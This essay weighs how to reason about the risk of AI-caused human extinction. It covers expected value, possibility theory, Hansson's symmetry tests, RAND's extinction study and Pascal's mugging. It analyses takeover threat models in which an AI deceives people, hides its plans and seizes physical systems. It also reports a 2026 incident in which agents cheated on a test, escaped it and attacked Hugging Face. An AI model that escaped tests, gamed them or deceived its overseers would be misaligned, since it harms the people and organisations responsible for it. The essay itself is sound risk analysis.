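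Suppose scientists calculate that an experiment has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. There is a 0.1 percent chance that their argument is unsound, and in that case the risk is 1 percent. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. This is eleven times the scientists' figure, and about 91 percent of it comes from the small chance that they have made a mistake. Checking the argument again would do more to reassure us than calculating the one in a million more exactly.

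The same formula lowers alarming estimates. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. We give the argument a 30 percent chance of being sound and think the risk is otherwise 2 percent. Then

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 = 28.4 percent.

If an argument implies a 90 percent chance of catastrophe when sound, a critic who gives it a 30 percent chance of being sound still faces a 27 percent risk, even assuming no danger if the argument fails. That is a reduction of more than two-thirds, but the remaining risk is still terrible. To get the total below 1 percent, the critic would have to give the argument less than about a 1.1 percent chance of being sound, and finding a few weak steps is rarely enough to justify that.

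Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, agrees that people have to allow for errors in their own assessments and says that this often matters most for unlikely disasters with grave consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this advice but conclude that anyone who follows it ends up with a guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong or what the risk would be if it were.

They are right, and the guess can greatly change the result. If the risk from the experiment when the scientists' argument is unsound were 0.01 percent rather than 1 percent, the total would fall from eleven in a million to 1.1 in a million. The formula is most useful for finding which guess the total depends on. It also makes very low estimates of AI risk harder to defend. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives a risk of 0.01 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that the argument is unsound, in which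 case the risk is 5 percent. The total is then about 0.5 percent, roughly fifty times the sceptic's figure.

### When a wide range is good enough

A wide range of probability estimates is enough to justify cheap measures that would also help with other problems. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a later essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value calculations for biological risks, though they still reject them for AI extinction. They cite a 2019 report by a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank. The board warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year.

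That would be at most about $16 billion a year for the whole world. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic were 1 in 1,000, the lower death toll would give 50,000 expected deaths a year. If preparation prevented only a tenth of these, each life saved would cost about $3.2 million. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, each would cost about $320,000. American regulators commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million, so preparation would be worth paying for at any probability in that range.

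Countries could agree on some measures against dangerous AI without agreeing on the probability of extinction. After this summer's attacks by AI agents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, sought a middle ground between people who fear extinction and security experts who see ordinary hacking. The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) lists their proposals, which include human oversight, real-time monitoring, AI systems that detect attacks, and plans for restoring water and power after an attack. A country that puts the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and one that puts it at 10 percent could both adopt these measures, because they would also limit the damage from human criminals.

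A wide range of probabilities isn't enough to guide decisions about measures that would do considerable harm for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small. A long halt to AI development might delay new medicines and cost companies a lot of money. A ban on releasing models that anyone can download and modify would mainly burden the people who use them. The decision to adopt either measure could reasonably depend on whether the probability is closer to 0.1 or 10 percent. So could the length of a halt, or the decision to let a company release a particular model.

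Governments can postpone part of such a decision by making it depend on something they can observe. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but warn that each milestone must be defined so that it measures something important. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The pair agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition was too weak to be much use to policymakers.

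Every one of these decisions depends on how much the policy would change the risk, which even an accurate p(doom) does not measure. Suppose one person believes a halt would reduce the chance of extinction from 90 to 89 percent, and another believes it would reduce it from 5 to 2 percent. The second person is much less worried but has three times as much reason to support the halt.

One reader of the 2024 essay noticed that a risk estimate also depends on how much prevention it assumes. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out is close to zero if we assume that someone will deflect it, but that is no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. We can calculate the asteroid risk if nobody acts, but it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two people who both say "10 percent" may therefore be assuming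 very different amounts of safety work.

Harford tells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They hadn't thought seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even with a perfect forecast, they would not have known what to build. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of extinction was exactly 10 percent would have a strong reason to act, but it would still have to find out whether halting AI development would make people safer or put them in more danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions would.

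## Can possibilities be assessed without probabilities?

Someone who distrusts every published estimate of the probability of AI extinction can still examine the claim that it could happen. They can check whether a scenario contradicts anything we know, work out what each step would require, and look for an equally well-supported possibility that favors the opposite policy. This rules out some scenarios and shows which parts of the others are conjecture, though it doesn't establish how likely they are.

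### Working through a disaster

Lee Clarke wanted planners to consider consequences as well as odds, and he argues in *Possibilistic thinking* that people and organisations already do this in many ways, often without recognising it. In an interview with the University of Chicago Press, he gives examples of doing it deliberately. Official lists of critical infrastructure mostly contain things an engineer would think of, such as power grids and telecommunications, but undertakers become just as critical in a severe flu epidemic, and so do first-grade teachers if a toxic cloud drifts towards a city. Clarke also tells people to assume that organisations will fail them in a disaster, so he recommends moving resources to the local level.

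A planner can discover that a city has too few undertakers for a disaster without estimating how likely the disaster is. But people can imagine far more disasters than anyone could prepare for, so planners also have to decide which ones to ignore, and Clarke's approach is less helpful for that.

### Shown to be possible, or merely not refuted

In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz proposed a way of sorting imagined disasters, using climate change as his example. He argued that where nobody can make reliable probabilistic forecasts, we may still know that some events are possible and others are not. In *Worst case scenarios versus fat tails* (2014), the climate scientist Judith Curry quotes his definition of a possible event as one that is logically and statistically consistent with our relevant background knowledge.

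On this approach, we can show that a scenario is possible, refute it, or do neither. Researchers have observed AI systems deceiving people, so deception by AI is possible. We can refute a scenario in which AI kills everyone with direct hits from existing nuclear weapons, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. Nobody has shown that an AI could design and spread diseases that would kill everyone, or that it couldn't.

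Betz wants scientific advisers to report the unrefuted scenarios and label them as unrefuted. An earlier paper, *VARIETIES OF POSSIBILITY* (Betz 2009), described this as a way out of a dilemma. Advisers who mention only what they have shown to be possible will leave out dangers that nobody has managed to study. But if they present everything they can't refute as equally possible, they will include almost any story about a system they barely understand.

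The sorting can also be wrong. Something nobody had thought of may happen, or new research may overturn the background knowledge people used to sort the scenarios. Curry worries that concentrating on one well-known danger makes people more likely to miss others.

Curry (2019) later put degrees of possibility on a numerical scale. An outcome scores at least 0.8 if it has happened before under comparable conditions, and between 0.1 and 0.5 if it depends on a model and on plausible inputs. These scores are not probabilities, so 0.9 doesn't mean the outcome will happen nine times in ten. She also says that serious disagreement among experts about whether an outcome is possible justifies calling it "borderline impossible", with a score below 0.1. That seems a mistake, because if AI experts disagreed seriously about whether AI could kill everyone, extinction would get this label however good the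 arguments on one side were. "Not refuted" would describe such an outcome better.

Her way of comparing worst cases is more useful. She calls a worst case "plausible" if it contains at most one borderline impossible assumption, and merely "possible" if it contains several but survives attempts to refute it. She warns against simply counting assumptions, since some may hardly affect the outcome. But the comparison encourages people who describe an AI catastrophe to say which of their assumptions are doubtful.

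Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist whose essay Curry was answering in 2014, says scientists have a professional duty to present the probabilities of extreme outcomes too, because the damage would be great. Curry replies that a probability curve misrepresents quantities about which we are deeply uncertain. *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023) points out that climate scientists regularly use groups of models to generate precise probabilities. AI forecasters have no comparable models of how people might lose control of AI, so Curry's reply is more persuasive for AI than for the climate.

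### The arithmetic of possibility

Possibility theory, which the computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade did much to develop, expresses the difference between "possible" and "certain" in numbers. An event A has a possibility Π(A) between 0, meaning that it is impossible, and 1, meaning that nothing we know would prevent it. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

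The event also has a necessity N(A), which measures how far our knowledge implies that it will happen:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

Suppose nothing we know would prevent humanity from getting through this century without an AI catastrophe. Then "no catastrophe" has a possibility of 1, and

N(catastrophe) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The catastrophe may also have a possibility of 1 while its necessity is still 0. In that case we can't rule out either outcome, and the probability of catastrophe could be 1 percent or 99 percent. Curry uses "alarmism" for presenting an unverified worst case as almost certain. In this notation, the alarmist has shown at most that the possibility is high, but writes as if the necessity were high too.

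A speaker can raise the necessity of a catastrophe only by lowering the possibility of avoiding it. Describing more ways for AI to kill people doesn't lower that possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in the title of their book that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. To support "dies" rather than "could die", they have to explain why alignment, oversight and every other way of surviving would fail.

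The rule for "or" also limits the effect of long lists. Suppose an assessor gives extinction a possibility of 0.1 through nuclear war, 0.5 through engineered diseases and 0.4 through greenhouse gases. The possibility of extinction by at least one of these routes is 0.5, and adding ten far-fetched routes leaves it at 0.5. This guards against the tendency, described by Tversky and Koehler, to judge an event more likely when it is split into scenarios. But the same rule would mislead a planner who faces a hundred unlikely disasters, because the chances of separate dangers add up.

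For chains of events, Curry cites the economist George Shackle. Shackle held that two events together are as surprising as the more surprising of the two, where the later event is judged assuming the earlier one has happened. If we apply this to possibilities, a chain is only as possible as its least possible step. Six steps with a possibility of 0.6 each would have a joint possibility of 0.6, whereas six probabilities of 60 percent multiply to about 4.7 percent.

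Yudkowsky complained that multiplying probabilities lets people make a danger look small just by describing it in more steps. Assessing possibilities without multiplying would prevent this. However, a scenario that needs six uncertain things to happen usually deserves less belief than one that needs only one of them.

Judging the steps together also matters, because each may be possible on its own even if the combination isn't. For all we know, a future AI might depend on people to run its power stations, or it might keep operating after killing everyone, but it could not do both.

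### Hansson's symmetry tests

Betz isn't sure that any general principle can guide decisions under such deep uncertainty, and he leaves the weighing of risks to democratically legitimate policymakers. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson aims only to discard arguments that shouldn't influence the decision at all. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) is about nanotechnology. Critics feared that it might replace the human race, while some companies promised that it would revive people whose bodies they had frozen.

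Hansson calls an argument that relies only on what could happen a "mere possibility argument". Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory holds a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, someone should tell him that it could be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. But people can make a similar argument against almost anything, since almost any action could lead to a conflict that ends in war.

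He proposes two tests. In the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important. For example, insect-sized flying robots could attack people, but they could also gather intelligence that might prevent a war. In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether something equally bad could happen just as easily without the action. Nanotechnology could widen the gap between rich and poor, but so could any other useful technology, so this is not a reason to stop nanotechnology in particular. The warning about the pistol passes both tests, because pulling the trigger has no comparable benefit and leaving the gun alone has no comparable danger.

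Suppose one person says that AI could kill everyone, so we should halt it. Another replies that halting AI could leave us without the means to survive another disaster, so we should continue. Both fear extinction, so neither outcome is more urgent to prevent. If all we know is that each is possible, we have no grounds for calling either more plausible, and the reply cancels the argument for a halt without showing that we should continue. Hansson says in a note that when the outcomes are equally urgent, a counterargument of this kind only invalidates the original one.

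This tie may not last once people fill in the details. The person who wants to continue needs an example of a disaster that could kill everyone, would arrive during the halt, and could be survived only with better AI than people already have. A natural plague is a weak example because humanity has survived many. An engineered plague is a stronger one, but better AI might also help someone engineer it.

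The fear of losing protection against another disaster is a much stronger objection to a permanent ban on all AI than to a pause on building superintelligence. A ban would take away tools that researchers already use, while a pause would leave them in place, and governments could end the pause in an emergency.

Hansson's tests also help with two common mistakes: considering only the possibilities that somebody has already mentioned, and choosing the ones that suit our existing views. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson 2011) makes the tests part of a longer procedure. Assessors first look for possibilities that point in different directions, then use science to refute some and make others more specific. After the symmetry tests, they judge how serious the remaining arguments are by considering whether the effects would be new, unlimited in space and time,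 or disruptive to complex systems. Finally, they look for a course of action they could defend in retrospect.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which carries out much of the scientific evaluation for AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the team of three, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed, and they examined three routes:

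| Route | What the team concluded | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not extinction, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads | Too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs |
| Engineered diseases | A plausible extinction threat, since a combination could probably kill nearly everyone infected | AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
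| Changing the climate | Not by adding carbon dioxide, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make Earth uninhabitable | AI would have to organise production and evade international monitoring |

Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999 percent would still leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

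The greenhouse gases come closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. They already exist, industry can produce them in bulk, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. In Betz's terms, the team has gone a long way towards showing that the gases could kill everyone, but the possibility that AI would use them for that purpose is merely unrefuted.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction, and that it would fail if it lacked any of them. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because some people would survive the first collapse and it would have to kill them too. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, but Vermeer thinks it plausible that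 someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

The study is good evidence against the belief that any sufficiently intelligent machine could easily kill everyone. It is weaker evidence that people are safe, because an AI might use a method nobody has imagined or combine several methods. A disease that left 800,000 survivors would be more dangerous if the climate were becoming uninhabitable at the same time. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) warns against neglecting relevant possibilities, among other mistakes.

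Vermeer also says that people don't need AI's help to destroy themselves, so Hansson's test of alternative causes applies again. If people could release the same gases or diseases without AI, the deadliness of those agents alone is no reason to halt AI. A supporter of a halt has to show what AI would add, such as the skill to design the diseases or a will to kill everyone that few people have. Vermeer would rather reduce nuclear weapons, restrict the gases and monitor pandemics better, all of which would help no matter who caused the danger. He rejects a halt because people value AI's benefits, a judgment that his team's analysis of the three routes can't establish.

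### Checkpoints on the way

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues start from the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing for resources, hunting or consuming the other species, or changing the environment. They argue that AI does none of these to humans at present and could start only after changes that people would notice, which they call "checkpoints".

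An AI that wanted our resources would first need a fully automated economy, including mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, because otherwise it would be killing the people who keep it running. To hunt us, it would need independent control of weapons of mass destruction. To change the climate through its own energy use, it would need many more data centres, which people would have to build.

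Both RAND's team and Richards and colleagues think an AI would need to control physical systems and operate without people, but they differ on how visible its progress would be. A checkpoint helps only if people notice it and act, and the AI in RAND's scenarios persuades people to hide its plans. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend tackling present-day scams and misinformation, much as companies already train staff to spot fraudulent emails. That may help, but people might still not notice a far more skilful deceiver.

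The automated economy may also be a less reliable checkpoint than it appears. Richards and colleagues say that a superintelligence would "presumably" recognise that it depended on us and want to preserve us. But an AI could misjudge that dependence, or pursue a goal that didn't require its own survival. The greenhouse gases in RAND's scenario would keep warming the planet for centuries after their release, so an AI that used them might not need a complete economy of its own.

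Richards and colleagues dispute the claim that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction, and that many of the species that died out were surely more intelligent than plants. This is a good objection to treating intelligence as the main cause of extinction. It is less reassuring about AI, because it suggests that something can wipe out other species without being intelligent or hostile.

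Richards and colleagues conclude that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, but their checkpoints are better evidence that it can't easily happen yet. To show that it will be unlikely later, they would need reasons to expect people to recognise the warnings and stop in time. Companies that profit from automation may not want to stop.

### A step that has already happened

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a kind of step that appears in many stories about AI takeover. The incident shows that AI agents can escape a test and attack an outside organisation together, which before then was merely an unrefuted possibility.

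No one has demonstrated the later steps towards extinction. The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, so the attack doesn't show that an AI would adopt extinction as an objective. It also doesn't show that AI could take control of weapons or chemical plants, create diseases that reach isolated communities, persuade people to conceal a long campaign, or keep operating without humans.

How much the attack should change our assessment depends partly on whether we combine the steps as possibilities or as probabilities. Suppose that before July someone gave "agents escape and attack together" a possibility of 0.5, and "they go on to control the physical systems needed for extinction" a possibility of 0.1. By Shackle's rule, the two steps together had a possibility of 0.1. The first step now has a possibility of 1, but the combined possibility is still 0.1, because control of the physical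 systems is as doubtful as before. If the same figures were probabilities, the combined probability would double from 5 to 10 percent.

The 0.1 is unchanged because it depends only on the weakest part of the story, while the probability doubled because one obstacle was removed. Under Shackle's rule, a second escape from a test would not change the assessment, but evidence that an AI had secretly taken control of a chemical plant would change it a lot.

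## Is even a small chance of extinction enough to justify action?

People who doubt that AI will kill everyone sometimes say that, with so much at stake, even a 1 percent chance would justify action. They could mean that governments should treat the 1 percent as a certainty, which was Dick Cheney's rule for nuclear terrorism. Or they could mean that a hundredth of an enormous loss is still enormous, which is ordinary expected-value reasoning. The two rules often lead to the same policy, but they lead to different decisions when the policy itself would kill many people.

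### The one percent doctrine

Cheney's rule comes from *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book about the Bush administration's pursuit of al-Qaeda. In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, on intelligence reports suggesting that Osama bin Laden and his deputy had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist in Kandahar shortly before September 11. In the London Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron identifies the scientist as Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that Mahmood's organisation once offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons.

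If there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He called this a "low-probability, high-impact event", according to Time magazine's introduction to *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, an extract from Suskind's book. In the passage that Suskind read aloud on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney added that it was not about analysis or "finding a preponderance of evidence".

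Cheney's 1 percent was the chance that scientists were helping al-Qaeda, which would still have had to obtain the nuclear material, build the bomb and deliver it. If al-Qaeda had a 1 in 20 chance of doing all three with their help, the chance of an explosion by this route was 0.05 percent. Officials who responded as if an explosion were certain would have overstated its probability by a factor of 2,000.

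Suskind wrote that the doctrine guided the administration for years and separated analysis from action. As an example of what this could lead to, Waldron describes how soldiers filled Grand Central Station at various times in 2003 because officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding map coordinates in digital images, a suspicion that came to almost nothing. He also argues that anyone who would allow torture to find a ticking nuclear bomb would, under the doctrine, have to allow it even if there were only a slight chance that the bomb existed and the prisoner knew where it was, since the doctrine treats that chance as a certainty.

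Waldron's longest example is Iraq. He thinks that few of the officials who sincerely believed Saddam Hussein might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance as low as 1 percent, and suggests one in three or one in five. Even so, weighing the danger might have led them to a different decision. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the weapons existed and, if they did, a 5 percent chance that terrorists would use them to kill 100,000 people. The expected toll was

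0.2 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 1,000 deaths.

Waldron puts the Iraqi deaths that followed the invasion in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

The claim that the doctrine shaped policy rests heavily on Suskind's account. Cheney's public remarks offer some support but are less extreme. In September 2002, discussing aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy, he said that the government had "10 percent, 20 percent, 30 percent" of the evidence, as The New York Times reported. Those figures are shares of the evidence rather than probabilities, and a person with a fifth of the evidence could be almost sure of the conclusion or have no idea whether it was true.

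### What each rule counts

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Under Cheney's rule, a 1 percent chance of extinction counts as 8.2 billion deaths. Under expected value, it counts as

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million deaths,

which is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Nobody needs Cheney's rule to take a 1 percent chance of extinction seriously.

Suppose the only way to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction was to give up a technology that would otherwise save 100 million lives. Under Cheney's rule, which treats the 1 percent risk as a certainty, we should give up the technology, because extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. If we compare expected deaths instead, we should keep it, because a 1 percent chance of losing 8.2 billion lives is an expected loss of 82 million, fewer than the technology would save.

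Cheney's rule is also a poor guide to reducing risk, so people who worry about AI should not want governments to use it. If every chance of 1 percent or more is treated as certain, a treaty that lowers the chance of extinction from 50 percent to 2 percent counts as achieving nothing, while a regulation that lowers it from 1 percent to 0.9 percent may count as saving everyone.

### Aeroplanes, gambles and mathematicians

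In a 2023 New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made a popular version of the small-chance argument. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone. They took the figure from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where it covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

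Almost everyone would refuse to board a plane if they had a 10 percent chance of dying on the flight, but they could be following different rules. Some might treat the 10 percent chance as a certainty, while others might weigh it against missing a holiday. Only the second group might board if they had a fatal illness that could be cured only at the destination. People who hope AI will cure diseases may see humanity's position as more like that patient's.

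Harari and colleagues mention such benefits, including a cure for cancer, but say that the height of this "skyscraper" doesn't matter if the foundation collapses. This comes close to Cheney's rule. The benefits would be worthless in that case, but by their own figure there is a 90 percent chance that the foundation holds, and then the benefits matter a great deal. They ask for less than this argument would allow, since they want companies to release AI no faster than societies can safely absorb it.

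The aeroplane comparison also understates their case, because a nervous passenger can stay at home, but nobody can choose to live on a planet without AI. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 New Scientist article, the AI researcher David Krueger suggests that many people might take the gamble of deploying a system with a 99 percent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

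A person who accepts this gamble receives nearly all the gain, but only one of the 8.2 billion lives at risk is their own. Other people can take the same gamble. If each attempt carries an independent 1 percent risk of extinction, the chance that humanity survives 69 of them is 0.99⁶⁹, or about 50 percent. Krueger uses the example to explain how people might lose control of AI even though nobody wants to, and he doesn't offer the 1 percent as an estimate for any real system.

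Gowers uses expected value, multiplying a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk by the world's population to get his figure of more than eight million lives. He also reports that Jacob Tsimerman, whose institute Gowers is advising, expects a treaty slowing AI development to do far more for safety than mathematics, especially in the short term.

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to assume as little as possible. He says that reasonable people should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. He argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology "that we can't be confident humanity would survive" warrants urgent research and precautions.

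Chappell's 1 percent is the probability that the technology will be developed, and he says only that it might be dangerous. His phrase "We can't be confident" is consistent with either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of survival. If the chance of survival is 90 percent, the overall probability of extinction is 0.1 percent, or 8.2 million expected deaths. If it is 10 percent, the probability of extinction is 0.9 percent, or about 74 million expected deaths. The difference hardly affects his case for research, but it could affect the case for a ban, and he doesn't specify what form the response should take.

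### When a precaution pays

Suppose that the chance of extinction is p₀ if we do nothing and p₁ if we adopt some measure, that extinction would be a loss L, and that the measure costs C. The expected loss is p₀L without the measure and p₁L + C with it. The measure is therefore worth its cost if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

To justify a measure against extinction, the reduction in probability it achieves times the loss from extinction has to exceed its cost. The total risk matters only because it limits how large the reduction can be. For example, no measure can take more than one percentage point off a 1 percent risk.

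If all we know is that extinction is possible, we know at most that p₀ is above zero. It could be 40 percent or one in a trillion, and we know even less about how far a particular measure would lower it. So we can't tell from a bare possibility whether the condition holds, however large L is. Gowers's argument has the same gap, because he calculates that a 0.1-point reduction would be worth eight million lives but only supposes that the reduction would happen.

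We can run the calculation backwards, as Mueller and Stewart did for terrorism. If each life is worth $10 million, about the value that American regulators use, the deaths of 8.2 billion people are a loss of $82 quadrillion. Dividing a measure's cost by that loss gives the smallest reduction that would justify it:

| Cost of the measure | Smallest reduction that pays |
|---|---|
| $100 million, perhaps a research institute | 1 in 820 million |
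| $100 billion, perhaps an international safety programme | 1 in 820,000 |
| $10 trillion, perhaps a long halt to AI development | 1 in 8,200, or about 0.012 percentage points |

Nobody could measure a reduction of 1 in 820 million, so neither the institute's founders nor their critics can show whether the institute will achieve it. Almost any plausible proposal would meet that threshold, including some that contradict each other, so meeting it is little reason to favour a proposal. Since money is limited, it is more useful to ask which proposals would reduce the risk most for the same cost.

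A reader who signed as fergusq replied to Chappell, questioning how much safety work would reduce the risk. He thought the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was far below 1 percent, but said safety work would be a poor use of resources even at 1 percent, because companies, universities and governments already fund a lot of it and nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist. This objection is better than "it probably won't happen" because it could be right even if the risk is high. It applies less to research on today's agents, which have already escaped from a test, than to research on a superintelligence that nobody can examine.

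### Small chances on the other side

Precautions can cause disasters too. Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle applies to Cheney's rule as well, because if people had to avoid every action with a 1 percent chance of causing significant harm, they could do almost nothing. Sunstein also noted that Cheney did not apply the rule to climate change.

Sunstein uses the term "substitute risks" for dangers that regulation creates or increases. Waldron's review gives the example of genetically modified rice. Banning it might prevent an ecological disaster, but people might starve without the extra food. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, describes two cases in which he thinks the precaution did more harm than the danger. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Americans burned coal and oil instead of building new nuclear plants, and the pollution surely did far more harm than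 the accident. Evans exaggerates when he says that the United States built no new nuclear plants for 30 years, since utilities finished dozens they had already started, but new orders did dry up. In his second case, long queues at airport security after September 11 led people to drive instead, which caused thousands of extra deaths on the roads.

To allow for these effects, we add them to the cost. If a measure raises the chance of some other disaster by q, and that disaster would be a loss M, the measure pays only if

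(p₀ − p₁) × L > C + q × M.

For example, suppose that halting AI development would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point but raise the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people by 0.2 points, because researchers would lack tools for making vaccines. The halt would then prevent 82 million expected deaths and cause 2 million. The added pandemic risk cancels only a small part of the benefit here, but with other figures it could cancel all of it.

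Cheney's rule can't weigh the risk from AI against the risk from a halt. If AI has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone and a halt has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone some other way, the rule treats both as certain and calls for preventing each, whatever that takes. Sunstein's own principle for catastrophes is closer to expected-value reasoning. According to the abstract of *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, it rests partly on the idea that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses.

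### Pascal's mugging

Expected value has its own problem when the stakes have no limit. Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring something far more valuable the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger claims magical powers and raises the offer until Pascal, who maximizes expected value, hands over the wallet.

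If the wallet holds $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger will pay, any promise above $100 trillion makes handing over the wallet worthwhile in expected value. Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. If he thinks a promise ten times as large is less than a tenth as likely to be kept, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. But Pascal would need a reason to think that the likelihood always falls that fast.

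The same structure appears in some arguments about extinction. In 2013, Bostrom calculated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If they all count, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives.

If only people alive today count, the same reduction in risk saves an expected 82 lives. A one in a billion chance that AI kills everyone would then amount to about eight expected deaths, too few to justify reorganising the world economy. The number of people alive limits the loss, so tiny probabilities can dominate the calculation only if we also count future generations or some other very large good.

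### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

It is hard to reject the mugger's offer without also rejecting sensible risks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent, so each seems well worth taking. You make 50,000 trades and die that night, because your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

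Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three awkward properties:

| Property | What the theory implies | In the devil's game |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | You should give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough | Take all 50,000 trades |
| Timidity | You may refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a reward to avoid a tiny fall in its probability | Refuse one of the trades |
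| Intransitivity | A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C | Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first |

Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and timid if there is one. With a limit, once you have a ticket for nearly as much happiness as can count, ten times as many years would add almost nothing, so you should keep your ticket. Beckstead and Thomas find such a limit more believable for extra years of one person's life than for other goods, and they especially doubt that more suffering could ever stop making an outcome worse.

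Another form of timidity is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. If you ignore anything less likely than one in a million, you would take about 13,800 trades in the devil's game and then refuse the next one, although its terms are just as good. A threshold also lets people divide a danger into pieces that each seem too small to count. If 10,000 laboratories each run a separate one-in-ten-million risk of releasing a lethal virus, each could ignore its own risk, although together they create a risk of about one in 1,000.

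Timidity can also make a choice depend on unrelated facts. If the value of happy lives has an upper limit, how much another happy life adds depends on how many people have already been happy, including people in remote places or the distant past. A reckless theory, by contrast, ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite certainty. Beckstead and Thomas add that someone who gives such a theory even a little credence, and handles moral uncertainty by expected value, will act recklessly too.

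Their paradox also works for losses. A person who is reckless about suffering would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of suffering for sufficiently longer. It would be similarly reckless to argue that people alive now should accept terrible sacrifices because of a one in a quadrillion chance of losing an enormous future to extinction.

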